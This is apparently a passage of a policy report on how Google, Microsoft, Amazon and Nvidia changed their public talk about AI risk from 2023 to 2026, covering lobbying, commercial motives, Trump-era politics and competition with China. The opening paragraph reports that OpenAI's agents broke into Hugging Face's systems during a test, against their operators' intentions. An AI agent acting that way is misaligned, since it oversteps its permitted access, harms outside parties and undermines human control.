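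In early 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* described loss of control as a set of hypothetical future scenarios that existing systems could not cause. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. This was loss of control on a small scale, because the agents acted against the intentions of the people running them and harmed an outside company. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, and people regained control.

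Hassabis and Smith did cite the year's hacking incidents, as reasons for more caution rather than less.

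## How far commercial interest explains the change

Commercial interest might explain the softer language, though new evidence does not. On this view, the companies wanted the same things in 2023 and 2025, mainly customers, investors and rules they could accept, but a different way of talking about AI risk had become more useful for getting them. This explanation works only if talk of extinction helped the companies in 2023, and many critics said at the time that it did.

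### The charge that danger was good for business

Some critics thought the warnings were advertising. Technology columnist Brian Merchant wrote in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). Olson argued in *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself* that if a technology might one day wipe out humanity, buyers will assume it can do a great deal for their business today. She recalled that Hassabis and Legg talked openly about the danger when they raised money for DeepMind from investors such as Peter Thiel. The example also counts against her argument, because DeepMind had no product to advertise at the time.

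Others thought the warnings were a way to shape the rules. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collects several versions of this argument, including that executives who warn of extinction get to dominate the discussion of regulation, and that they can call for rules on future systems while avoiding rules on the ones they already sell. Altman's position in 2023 fits the second point well.

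The third complaint was that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. An essay in Scientific American listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the extinction narrative a diversion by people investing heavily in AI companies, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Google had forced her out after she helped write a paper on the harms of large language models.

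*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compared the AI companies with the tobacco industry, which fought regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm. Kayser-Bril argued that AI executives had instead flooded politicians with warnings of future harms. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that companies had adopted in the United States. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives saw that the story worked and kept telling it, without having planned this together.

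The order of events in von der Leyen's speech is suggestive, but she could have admired voluntary rules for other reasons. The one experiment on whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from current harms suggests that they don't. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about current harms. The finding is weaker evidence about legislators, who have to choose which bill to work on.

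### Lovely's reply

Lovely argued in December 2024 that if talk of extinction served the big technology companies, their chief executives should have been its loudest promoters. He reviewed their statements and found that Musk was the only current leader of these companies who had explicitly said AI could end humanity. Most of the others dismissed the idea. In the two years after ChatGPT appeared, Huang compared AI to a microwave oven and Nvidia's market value grew from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion.

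At least one executive saw a commercial reason to keep quiet about AI risk. Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, according to Metz's *Genius Makers*. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI.

This is a good reply to the idea of a Big Tech conspiracy, but a weaker one when the charge is made against the AI laboratories, which in their early years had little to sell but needed to attract investors and engineers. Lovely partly concedes this when he writes that if AI companies ever needed doomsday fears for this, they no longer do. An employee of one leading laboratory told him that the founders' concern was usually genuine, though the employee was anonymous and had an obvious loyalty to the company.

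The charge is plausible only for Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Nvidia never used the sales pitch, so they can't have dropped it. Microsoft could perhaps have profited from OpenAI's warnings while Nadella said he wasn't worried, but nobody has shown that it did.

### What Google and Microsoft asked for in Brussels

Europe is a better test, because some of the companies' private requests there later became public. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act put most of its duties on risky uses of AI. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament also wanted duties for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products depend. Its June 2023 draft would have required developers to show regulators the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

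Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) gives the fullest account of the lobbying. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, used freedom of information requests to get minutes of a Commission meeting and position papers that the companies had sent to EU governments.

In March 2023 Microsoft told the European Commission that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Two months later it asked the US government to license the technology. During the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts who would have helped check foundation models. That is hard to reconcile with Smith's testimony in September, when he welcomed a Senate plan for an independent body to license such models.

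Microsoft was more consistent about which models the law should cover. In a paper dated 13 October, it argued that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models, much as its American blueprint had. Google wanted even less regulation, and a few days later it asked negotiators to reject the planned tier of rules for the most advanced models, which might have included regular checks by independent auditors. Google compared such rules to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

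Two weeks later, at Bletchley, Google agreed to let governments help test its new models. Testing was roughly what it had said it preferred, so the two positions were consistent. But the European law would have included penalties, which the Bletchley agreement did not.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) claims that the companies had "fiercely resisted any form of regulation of foundation models" in private. The group's own documents show that this overstates Microsoft's opposition, since Microsoft had welcomed the Parliament's approach as more targeted than the alternative.

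The group also counted meetings on AI. By October 2023, members of the European Parliament had registered 277, of which 185 were with companies and trade associations and about one in ten was with civil society groups. Senior Commission officials held 97 that year: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Ten of the 97 were with Google. These counts don't show what anyone said or whether the lobbying worked. The governments of France, Germany and Italy were also resisting rules on foundation models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The final law, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, still put duties on the most capable general-purpose models.

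The companies' lobbying had begun well before the extinction statement. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Corporate Europe Observatory, February 2023) described intense corporate pressure at every stage of the EU's AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that OpenAI had told EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Google and Microsoft had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put a general model to a risky use, rather than on its developer. Google made nearly the same argument to the Trump administration in March 2025.

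The lobbying continued after the public language had softened. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports a complaint that technology companies tried to weaken the code of practice that tells developers how to comply with the EU AI Act. The companies' interests on this subject therefore look fairly constant from 2022 onward.

Public support for "regulation" had always committed companies to little. Tallberg (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, found that every type of organization that responded to EU consultations, including businesses, expressed concern about AI and supported regulation in some form. A company's opinion of a particular clause is far more informative than its support for regulation in general.

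### What the companies had at stake by early 2025

The companies' commercial interests may not have changed in kind, but they had grown much larger. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $32 billion in 2023 and $53 billion in 2024, most of it on servers and data centers. Six days before Pichai spoke in Paris, the company told investors to expect about $75 billion in 2025. Amazon's capital spending rose from about $53 billion in 2023 to $83 billion in 2024. In the January 2025 post where Smith argued against heavy-handed regulation, he also wrote that Microsoft would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers that fiscal year. Much of this money went to Nvidia, whose sales rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025.

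A company that has built a data center needs customers to use it. If countries adopt AI late, they lose its benefits and Google is left with idle servers. The companies therefore had a stronger commercial reason to talk about missed opportunities than in 2023, when they were still deciding how much to build. This motive doesn't show that Pichai was insincere in Paris, since he could believe that AI helps poor countries and also want to sell it to them.

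The investments in AI laboratories fit the commercial explanation less well. According to Perrigo, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by June 2023, which was nearly all that it had invested by October 2025. It had therefore committed most of the money by the time it asked for a licensing agency. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between September 2023 and November 2024, and Google had invested about $3 billion by early 2025. Anthropic talked about the dangers of AI more than any other laboratory, but investing in it did not lead Amazon's leaders to talk about them.

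The companies' legal exposure also grew. Corporate Europe Observatory noted that by late 2023 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all faced copyright suits over their training data. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the investments that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made in OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. That November the Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its AI investments, but it dropped the demand in March 2025.

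An executive who says that his product could kill millions gives a future plaintiff evidence that the company foresaw the harm. This might explain some caution in speeches, and it fits with the opposition to liability in California. But the same companies were publishing safety frameworks that described severe risks in detail, which would be at least as useful to a plaintiff. This makes legal caution a weaker explanation for the executives' silence.

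### What researchers have counted

In *Generative Influence*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted the people who had reported lobbying in Washington on AI, autonomous vehicles and data centers. They searched disclosure reports to the House of Representatives for mentions of these topics.

| Year | Lobbyists who reported AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
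|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

In 2025 Microsoft had 63 lobbyists who worked on AI, Amazon 48, Google 45 and Nvidia 28. These counts include lobbyists for whom AI was only a small part of the job, and lobbying disclosures don't show whether a company wanted a rule or wanted to stop one.

The number of AI lobbyists grew fastest in 2023, when executives were signing the extinction statement and asking for rules. It rose by about 66% that year, 40% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. OpenSecrets, which counts organizations instead of people, also found a jump in 2023. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* gives its count for that year as 460, up more than 190% in a year, and Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* gives 774 for 2025. Microsoft spent $10.1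 million on all its lobbying in 2025, about an eight-thousandth of the $80 billion it had planned to spend on AI data centers in its 2025 fiscal year, so lobbying is worth the money even if it rarely works.

Studies of language have been smaller or less direct. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, including the one where Smith and Dally testified. The 21 witnesses, who gave 15 hours of testimony, came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. She found that participants used their accounts of AI's future to argue for some kinds of regulation and to portray others as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Her method is interpretive, and she is openly skeptical of the industry, but she shows that people were already making this kind of argument while Democrats controlled the Senate.

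*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that by 2025 the companies had thoroughly adopted the government's national security framing. It quotes their filings on the AI Action Plan, including Google's phrase "global AI competition". A handful of quotations can show that the companies used this framing, but not how much more common it had become since 2023.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a University of Washington paper, tested whether companies get their way by overwhelming regulators with technical information. The researchers used language models to extract the citations from 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests about AI. Businesses had a low citation rate, even after allowing for the length of their comments. The paper concluded that public comments alone give little support to the theory. Companies may not need to cite sources if officials already agree with them,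 or if they can make their case in meetings.

### Where the explanation fails

Commercial interest explains what the companies asked governments for better than it explains what their executives said about danger. Companies acting on commercial interest would welcome rules in general but object when a particular rule might bind them, as Google did in Brussels and again in California. The company with the most to lose from a slowdown would also be the most dismissive of the danger, as Nvidia was throughout.

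But commercial interest can't be tested as an explanation if every remark counts as self-serving. Critics said in 2023 that warning of extinction was good for business, and in 2025 that keeping quiet about it was. Both claims can be true if circumstances changed, for example because the companies no longer needed to impress investors and had data centers to fill. Someone who makes that argument should say what behavior by an executive would count against it.

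Hassabis's record is evidence against the commercial explanation, because he shared Pichai's commercial interests yet kept warning of catastrophe through 2025. A critic could reply that a slowdown in 2026 would have hurt Google less than its rivals, but that can't explain why he said in July 2025, when he wasn't asking for a slowdown, that the chance of catastrophe was not negligible. Horvitz went further by publicly criticizing a ban on state laws, even though his employer's lobbyists were reportedly pressing for the ban.

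Companies in similar positions also behaved differently. In 2023 Microsoft and Google both sold cloud services and had access to frontier models, so a licensing agency would have protected both from newcomers, but Microsoft asked for one and Google opposed it. Anthropic and OpenAI both depended on outside investors, and SB 1047 would have covered both, but Anthropic thought the amended bill was worth having and OpenAI preferred to wait for Congress. The values of each company's leaders probably mattered, as did their guesses about which rules were coming anyway.

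The timing is also hard to explain by commercial interest alone. Lobbying grew fastest in 2023 and capital spending climbed throughout 2024, so if money were the only cause, the public language should have softened gradually over those two years. Nadella's did soften early, but the clearest statements from Google and Microsoft came within about ten weeks of each other. Smith published his post against heavy-handed regulation on 3 January 2025, seventeen days before Trump took office, and Google's filing on the AI Action Plan followed on 13 March.

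## How the second Trump administration affected what executives said

Language at Google and Microsoft changed most sharply between 3 January and 13 March 2025, around Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests political accommodation, in which a company changes what it says and does to please a government that can help or hurt it.

Accommodation can happen when the government controls something a company needs, such as an export license or the outcome of a lawsuit. The company's leaders say more of what the president likes to hear when he or his officials are listening, whether or not they have changed their minds about AI. If this happened at the four companies, their language should have moved toward the president's after the November 2024 election, most of all in Washington. It should also have stayed close to his in 2026, when he dismissed fears of AI more bluntly than before.

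### What the government could give or withhold

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day he took office, in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's measures, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179—Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In it he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write the AI Action Plan within 180 days. He also wrote that AI had to be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

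Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI ended developers' duty to report safety tests. The companies did not have to do anything to get the repeal, because the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024. But it made the new president's low opinion of safety rules clear to them.

Nvidia needed more from the administration than Google, Microsoft or Amazon did, because officials decide chip by chip what it may sell to China. In April 2025, days after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, the government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with Biden's export rules. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. Huang met Trump in July, and Nvidia then announced that the licenses would be granted. In August it agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. On 8 December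 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government.

In May 2026 Huang joined Trump's flight to Beijing during a refueling stop in Alaska. The investment site 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Trump Bought Up to $5 Million of Nvidia Stock* (2026) that the government approved AI export deals on the first day of the visit, and that Trump had bought between $1 million and $5 million of Nvidia shares earlier that year. Access to Trump hadn't protected Nvidia in April 2025, but after that the main decisions favored the company, usually in exchange for concessions.

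The administration also controlled antitrust enforcement. In the AI Action Plan, it told officials to review past settlements and investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had begun under Biden, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. The companies benefited unevenly. In March 2025, six days before Google filed its comments on the plan, the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments, but it still wanted Google to sell the Chrome browser. In September, Amazon paid $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case over how it signed people up for Prime.

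The companies also wanted Washington to stop the states from writing their own AI laws. The Senate rejected a proposed moratorium on such laws in July 2025, although lobbyists for Microsoft and other large technology companies had reportedly pressed for it, and an attempt to put similar language into the annual defense bill failed that autumn. In early December Huang told reporters in Washington that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. About a week later Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some of them. In it he boasted of having revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

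A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the companies still needed Congress to pass the federal preemption they wanted. The president was asking Congress for it, which gave them a continuing reason to stay on good terms with him. The law firm Skadden (2025) had made a similar point about the AI Action Plan, advising clients that it promised AI developers a wide range of business opportunities and that they could influence the details by responding to later requests for comment.

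### Donations, dinners and pledges

Five weeks after the election, Amazon announced a gift to Trump's inauguration of $1 million in cash and streaming of the event worth another $1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Donates to Trump’s Inauguration as Bezos Plans Visit* (2024). Microsoft and Google confirmed gifts of $1 million each on 9 January 2025, six days after Smith's post against heavy-handed regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft, Google, Adobe Give $1 Million Each to Inaugural* (2025). Nvidia also gave $1 million, according to an official filing cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet.

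Some of these sums are too low. Amazon and Microsoft later told Congress that they gave more than the inaugural committee disclosed, according to NOTUS's *Major Corporations Reported Bigger Donations to Trump’s Inauguration Than His Committee Disclosed*. The committee raised nearly $250 million, about four times what Biden's raised in 2021. Pichai and Bezos had some of the best seats at the ceremony, which usually go to the president's family and former presidents (Newsday, 2025). Huang was traveling in Asia and did not attend.

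On 4 September 2025 Trump hosted technology executives at a White House dinner and asked them how much they were investing in the United States. Pichai said $250 billion over two years, and Nadella said up to $80 billion a year. Zuckerberg promised at least $600 billion, and a microphone then caught him telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number the president wanted. These pledges are poor evidence of new spending, since the companies were already building data centers as fast as they could. Pichai also thanked the administration for its constructive dialogue over the search case, two days after a judge had ruled that Google did not have to sell Chrome. Huang did not attend, and Fortune (2025) reported that he usually prefers one-on-one meetings to such events.

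All four companies gave to the ballroom Trump was building at the White House. Much of Google's contribution came from a September 2025 settlement in which its subsidiary YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to end Trump's lawsuit over his suspended account, with $22 million of it going to the ballroom. Microsoft told senators that a fundraiser had approached it, and Amazon said its contact with the fundraisers began in August, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia Answer Warren’s Ballroom Donations Query* (2026).

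*Banquet of Greed*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 14 of the 24 corporate donors it studied faced federal enforcement cases or had seen the administration suspend them. The figure is less damning than it looks, because very large companies are nearly always in some dispute with the government and the report did not compare the donors with companies that had not donated.

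| Occasion | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inauguration, January 2025 | $1 million | At least $1 million | At least $1 million, plus streaming | $1 million |
| White House ballroom, 2025 | Donated | Donated | Donated | Donated |
| White House safety accord, 29 September 2026 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| AI tools and computing for federal science, October 2026 | $150 million | — | — | $1 billion |

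Huang was the most effusive. He told reporters that he was "incredibly proud and delighted" to help pay for the ballroom, according to NOTUS. Revolving Door Project's *Jensen Huang*, a critical profile by the watchdog group, records him saying at Nvidia's 2025 conference in Washington that he had come "to inform and to be in service of the president". These remarks praised Trump, but Huang's opinion of AI risk was the same as in 2023, when he had no such reason to please the White House. The donations show that the companies wanted Trump's goodwill, and a million dollars was a trivial price for it. Whether they also changed how they talked about AI risk to win his goodwill depends on the timing of the change and the audience.

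### What changed before and after the election

Much of the softening came before the election. Nadella was "not at all worried" about AGI by June 2023, the same month Google opposed a single AI regulator. Dally called uncontrollable AGI science fiction that September, and in October Google asked European negotiators to reject their strictest tier of rules. Pichai was already calling AI a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" two months before Trump won. Executives who expected a Trump victory might have adjusted their tone in the summer of 2024, but that expectation is unlikely to explain what they said in 2023.

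The changes after the election were narrower and more political. In his January 2025 post against heavy-handed regulation, Smith praised the AI policies of Trump's first term, and Microsoft no longer asked for the licensing agency he had proposed in 2023. In March 2025, Google complained to the White House about "disproportionate" attention to AI's risks.

Smith also had reason to drop the request for a licensing agency because nobody in the new government would have created one. The Republicans had promised to repeal even Biden's reporting requirement. He may have dropped the request for that reason alone, without trying to please the administration, and his filing would look the same either way.

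Google's complaint is a better sign of accommodation, because the company could have asked for transmission lines or fair use without that sentence. The sentence mainly put Google on the administration's side of an argument about the previous government.

### Washington, Brussels and New Delhi

In Paris in February 2025, speaking to an audience of mostly foreign heads of government, Pichai didn't mention China or American leadership. A month later, in its filing for the White House, Google asked for help to win the "global AI competition". Pichai left out China again in New Delhi in 2026, where he also asked governments to address "key risks".

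Smith made a similar switch in eight days. On 30 April 2025, he promised in Brussels that Microsoft would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise was aimed at Europeans who feared that Trump might give such an order. On 8 May, he testified in Washington at a Senate hearing on how the United States could win the AI race. The two messages suited different audiences but didn't conflict.

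The clearest contrast came that summer. The administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, imposed no tests on developers, but by 1 August Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories of its safety chapter agreed to assess four dangers from their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Google had left loss of control out of its filing in Washington four months earlier. When Walker announced that Google would sign, he still complained that Europe's rules could slow AI development there.

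Signing the code was the simplest way for the companies to show that they were complying with the EU's AI Act, so it is poor evidence that their executives were privately afraid. But it does show that what the executives said about loss of control depended partly on what each government required, and that their silence in Washington did not mean the companies had stopped working on the problem.

Hassabis and Huang are exceptions. They gave much the same message wherever they went, and they disagreed with each other about the danger.

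### Whether the companies did the same under Biden

A defender of the companies could say that they court every government, and that nobody complained when they courted Biden's. Google, Microsoft and Amazon made voluntary commitments at the Biden White House in July 2023, and Nvidia followed that September. The companies adopted that administration's language of risk, just as they adopted the Trump administration's language of dominance in 2025.

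Microsoft gave $500,000 to Trump's first inauguration and the same amount to Biden's. In 2017 Google, Amazon and Microsoft all gave money to Trump and still criticized his immigration policy afterward, according to *Google, Amazon, and Microsoft Donated to Donald Trump's Inauguration* (Shen, 2017).

But the companies courted the president on a larger scale in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Microsoft donates $1 million to Trump inauguration* reported that Microsoft had doubled its earlier gifts. The company's help paying for a president's ballroom had no comparable precedent. Trump also took a more personal interest in individual companies than Biden had. He publicly decided which chips Nvidia could sell, and he was the plaintiff in the case that YouTube settled.

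Each government mainly influenced the companies' vocabulary and their sense of which requests were worth making. If the companies adapted everything they said to every government, as the defense implies, their calls for regulation in 2023 would be no more sincere than their complaints about it in 2025, and there would be less of a change to explain. But Microsoft proposed a licensing agency that the Biden administration had never adopted as its policy, and Google and Nvidia did not simply echo Biden in 2023 either.

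### Trump's call with Huang and the rejection of guardrails

Trump gave executives a much clearer signal in September 2026. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He accused Amodei by name of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" (Raj, 2026, *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*).

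The same day, Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone for about five minutes. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," Trump said, and he called the whole thing a hoax. He conceded that the government had to act prudently but said this did not mean stopping an industry. He suggested that the critics might be helping China.

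Huang told Trump that he had seen through the complexity of the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*. Axios's Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, described the two men as increasingly united in rejecting AI "doomerism". But Huang was more careful than the president. He praised the courage of Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who had resigned over the dangers of AI, and said that companies should take whistleblowers seriously. He objected to predictions of doom and to what he called a false choice between speed and safety. He said AI laboratories could pause voluntarily "if they feel that their company is out of control".

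The call is weak evidence that Trump influenced Huang, because Huang had already been dismissing such fears for three years. Gulf News' *Trump crashes Jensen Huang’s live interview* cites the most recent earlier example, a July interview. Huang may instead have influenced Trump, since the two had been talking in private for more than a year. Huang also had an immediate reason to welcome the president's help, as Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% that day on fears of a slowdown.

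The call is a better test for Google and Microsoft, because their executives had good reason to fall silent after it. Vance told reporters that it felt a "bit weird" for AI companies to be "begging the government to regulate them", according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026). He had voiced a stronger form of this suspicion in Paris.

Google's Demis Hassabis and Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Brad Smith all still spoke publicly about AI risk in October 2025. Smith called for mandatory incident reporting about a week after Trump gave Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, the National Medal of Technology and Innovation.

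The government could still reward or punish companies that month. On 8 October, hours before the medal ceremony, Vance announced that the administration was suspending Microsoft and other companies from a visa program in a dispute over foreign workers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge*. At the same event, the White House announced the gifts of computing from Nvidia and Google. If fear of Trump had been the main reason Smith held back his demands in 2025, he should have held them back in October 2026 as well.

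Speaking out had also become less risky. In June 2026 the administration set up a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, said after the accord that Congress would eventually have to legislate on AI safety. Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for restraint, so another executive who did so was unlikely to attract much of the president's anger. The hacking incidents and the softer mood among Republicans both came after early 2025. The incidents probably explain why Smith and Hassabis spoke up, and the softer mood may explain why it was safe to.

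### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

Two weeks after calling the danger of AI a hoax, Trump signed a one-page safety agreement with six AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Pichai signed for Google and Huang for Nvidia. The other signers were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and OpenAI president Greg Brockman.

The companies had done much of the drafting. According to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico, Zuckerberg discussed the idea with Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and sent round a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September. Huang helped gather support among the guests.

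The signers agreed to four layers of checks, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team to make sure that those controls work.
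- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive the findings.

Most of the signers had made similar promises to Biden in 2023, and AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* noted that they were already doing some of this. The audits and board committees went further than the 2023 text, but the accord had no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" the technology. The accord left open turning the four steps into law.

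Google and Nvidia again promised a president that they would guard against loss of control, although Google had left the subject out of its 2025 filing and Huang had said eleven days earlier that there was no chance of the world ending by 2030. The companies may have been accommodating Trump by giving him a way to answer public alarm without passing a law, weeks before the midterm elections, and they got an agreement they had largely written themselves. They were not repeating his opinions, since he had just called the fears a hoax.

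Nadella and Bezos attended the lunch, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. As with the extinction statement, the missing signatures are hard to interpret. Microsoft cannot have thought the accord too demanding in principle, because within about two weeks Smith was asking for legal duties that went further. Amazon's position is harder to judge because its leaders had again said little. Pichai, who did sign, said that week that Google would release its newest model "as soon as we can and as safely as we can", according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

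The two companies had apparently still not joined by December. On 3 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*), members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six signers to discuss how to carry out the accord. The original text had set no deadlines, but the signers now agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date, according to Reuters' article of the same title.

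On 17 November Nadella announced Microsoft's AI Transparency Initiative, in which more than 40 organizations would develop open standards for checking what AI models and agents do. Microsoft (2026) said that it would also expand its role in a federal program on standards for AI agents. By then Trump had told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the federal program's name began with "SI", but Microsoft still called its own products AI.

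## How competition with China entered the companies' account of risk

In 2023, China came up mostly as a government that might misuse AI. By 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia were treating it mainly as a rival that might win the world's customers. Nvidia had already told Congress in 2023 that restrictions at home would give the American lead to somebody else. Trump made a much blunter version of this argument in September 2026, when he told Huang's audience that critics of AI might be helping China.

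### China in the 2023 statements

At the September 2023 hearing where Smith and Dally testified, senators raised China more often than the companies did. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, asked about Chinese influence campaigns. Hawley asked whether Microsoft was "too entwined with China", where it had about 10,000 employees, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). Smith answered that China accounted for 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue and that the company tightly limited what it offered there, especially facial recognition. He also said Microsoft believed China had directed a campaign blaming that summer's Maui fire on an American weather weapon.

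These were all worries about misuse, so Smith wanted export controls that covered chips, cloud services and AI models together. Under his proposal, a country that worried American officials might still get access to Nvidia's chips, but only in a licensed data center whose operator knew its customers and blocked certain uses.

Smith (2023) was already arguing in his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. He recalled that Germany invented the printing press, but that the Dutch and the English were the first to truly embrace printed books and soon led in commerce. He did not present China as the rival in this argument, and he supported licensing in the same testimony.

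Dally came closest to the way company leaders would talk in 2025. If customers couldn't buy AI chips from Nvidia, he said, they would buy them elsewhere, and programmers would start writing software for those chips instead. He gave Singapore as an example of a country that might take the lead this way. Smith replied that he understood the argument that somebody else would make the sale, but that a company needed principles and that preventing abuse was "the best reason in the world to lose some business".

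In *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, Google asked governments that year to invest in "innovation and competitiveness", but it presented this as a way to spread economic gains and limit job losses. *Why we focus on AI*, a statement by Manyika, Dean and colleagues that Hassabis and Pichai also signed, emphasized earning public trust and working with others, including governments and citizens, "to get AI right".

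### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 worked through problems step by step, as OpenAI's o1 did, and came close to o1 on several tests. Anyone could download it. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on, not counting research and earlier experiments. Nvidia's shares fell sharply a week after the release because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips.

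The executives responded to DeepSeek's R1 model mostly in commercial terms. Nadella posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!", a reference to a nineteenth-century economist's observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. He thought cheaper AI would likewise lead people to use far more of it. Microsoft began offering R1 to its cloud customers on 29 January, and Amazon did so a day later. Jassy told investors that he was impressed by DeepSeek's training methods and did not expect lower costs to reduce total spending. Nvidia praised the model and pointed out that running it took many Nvidia chips. Pichai complimented DeepSeek's team, and Hassabis called R1 the best work he had seen from China, though he saw no new scientific advance in it.

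Most of the alarm about DeepSeek came from outside the four companies. Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in an essay that its success made export controls more important, and OpenAI told the White House in March that the Chinese state controlled DeepSeek.

R1 also raised a question about misuse risk, since a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. Microsoft said it had tested R1 for safety before offering it, but the executives' best-known reactions were about cost and demand.

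Microsoft and Nvidia were already arguing that China was close behind before DeepSeek released R1, which made the claim much easier to believe. In a post against heavy-handed regulation seventeen days before the release, Smith warned that China was offering developing countries subsidized access to chips. Nvidia attacked Biden's last export rule a week before the release.

### Google's new AI principles

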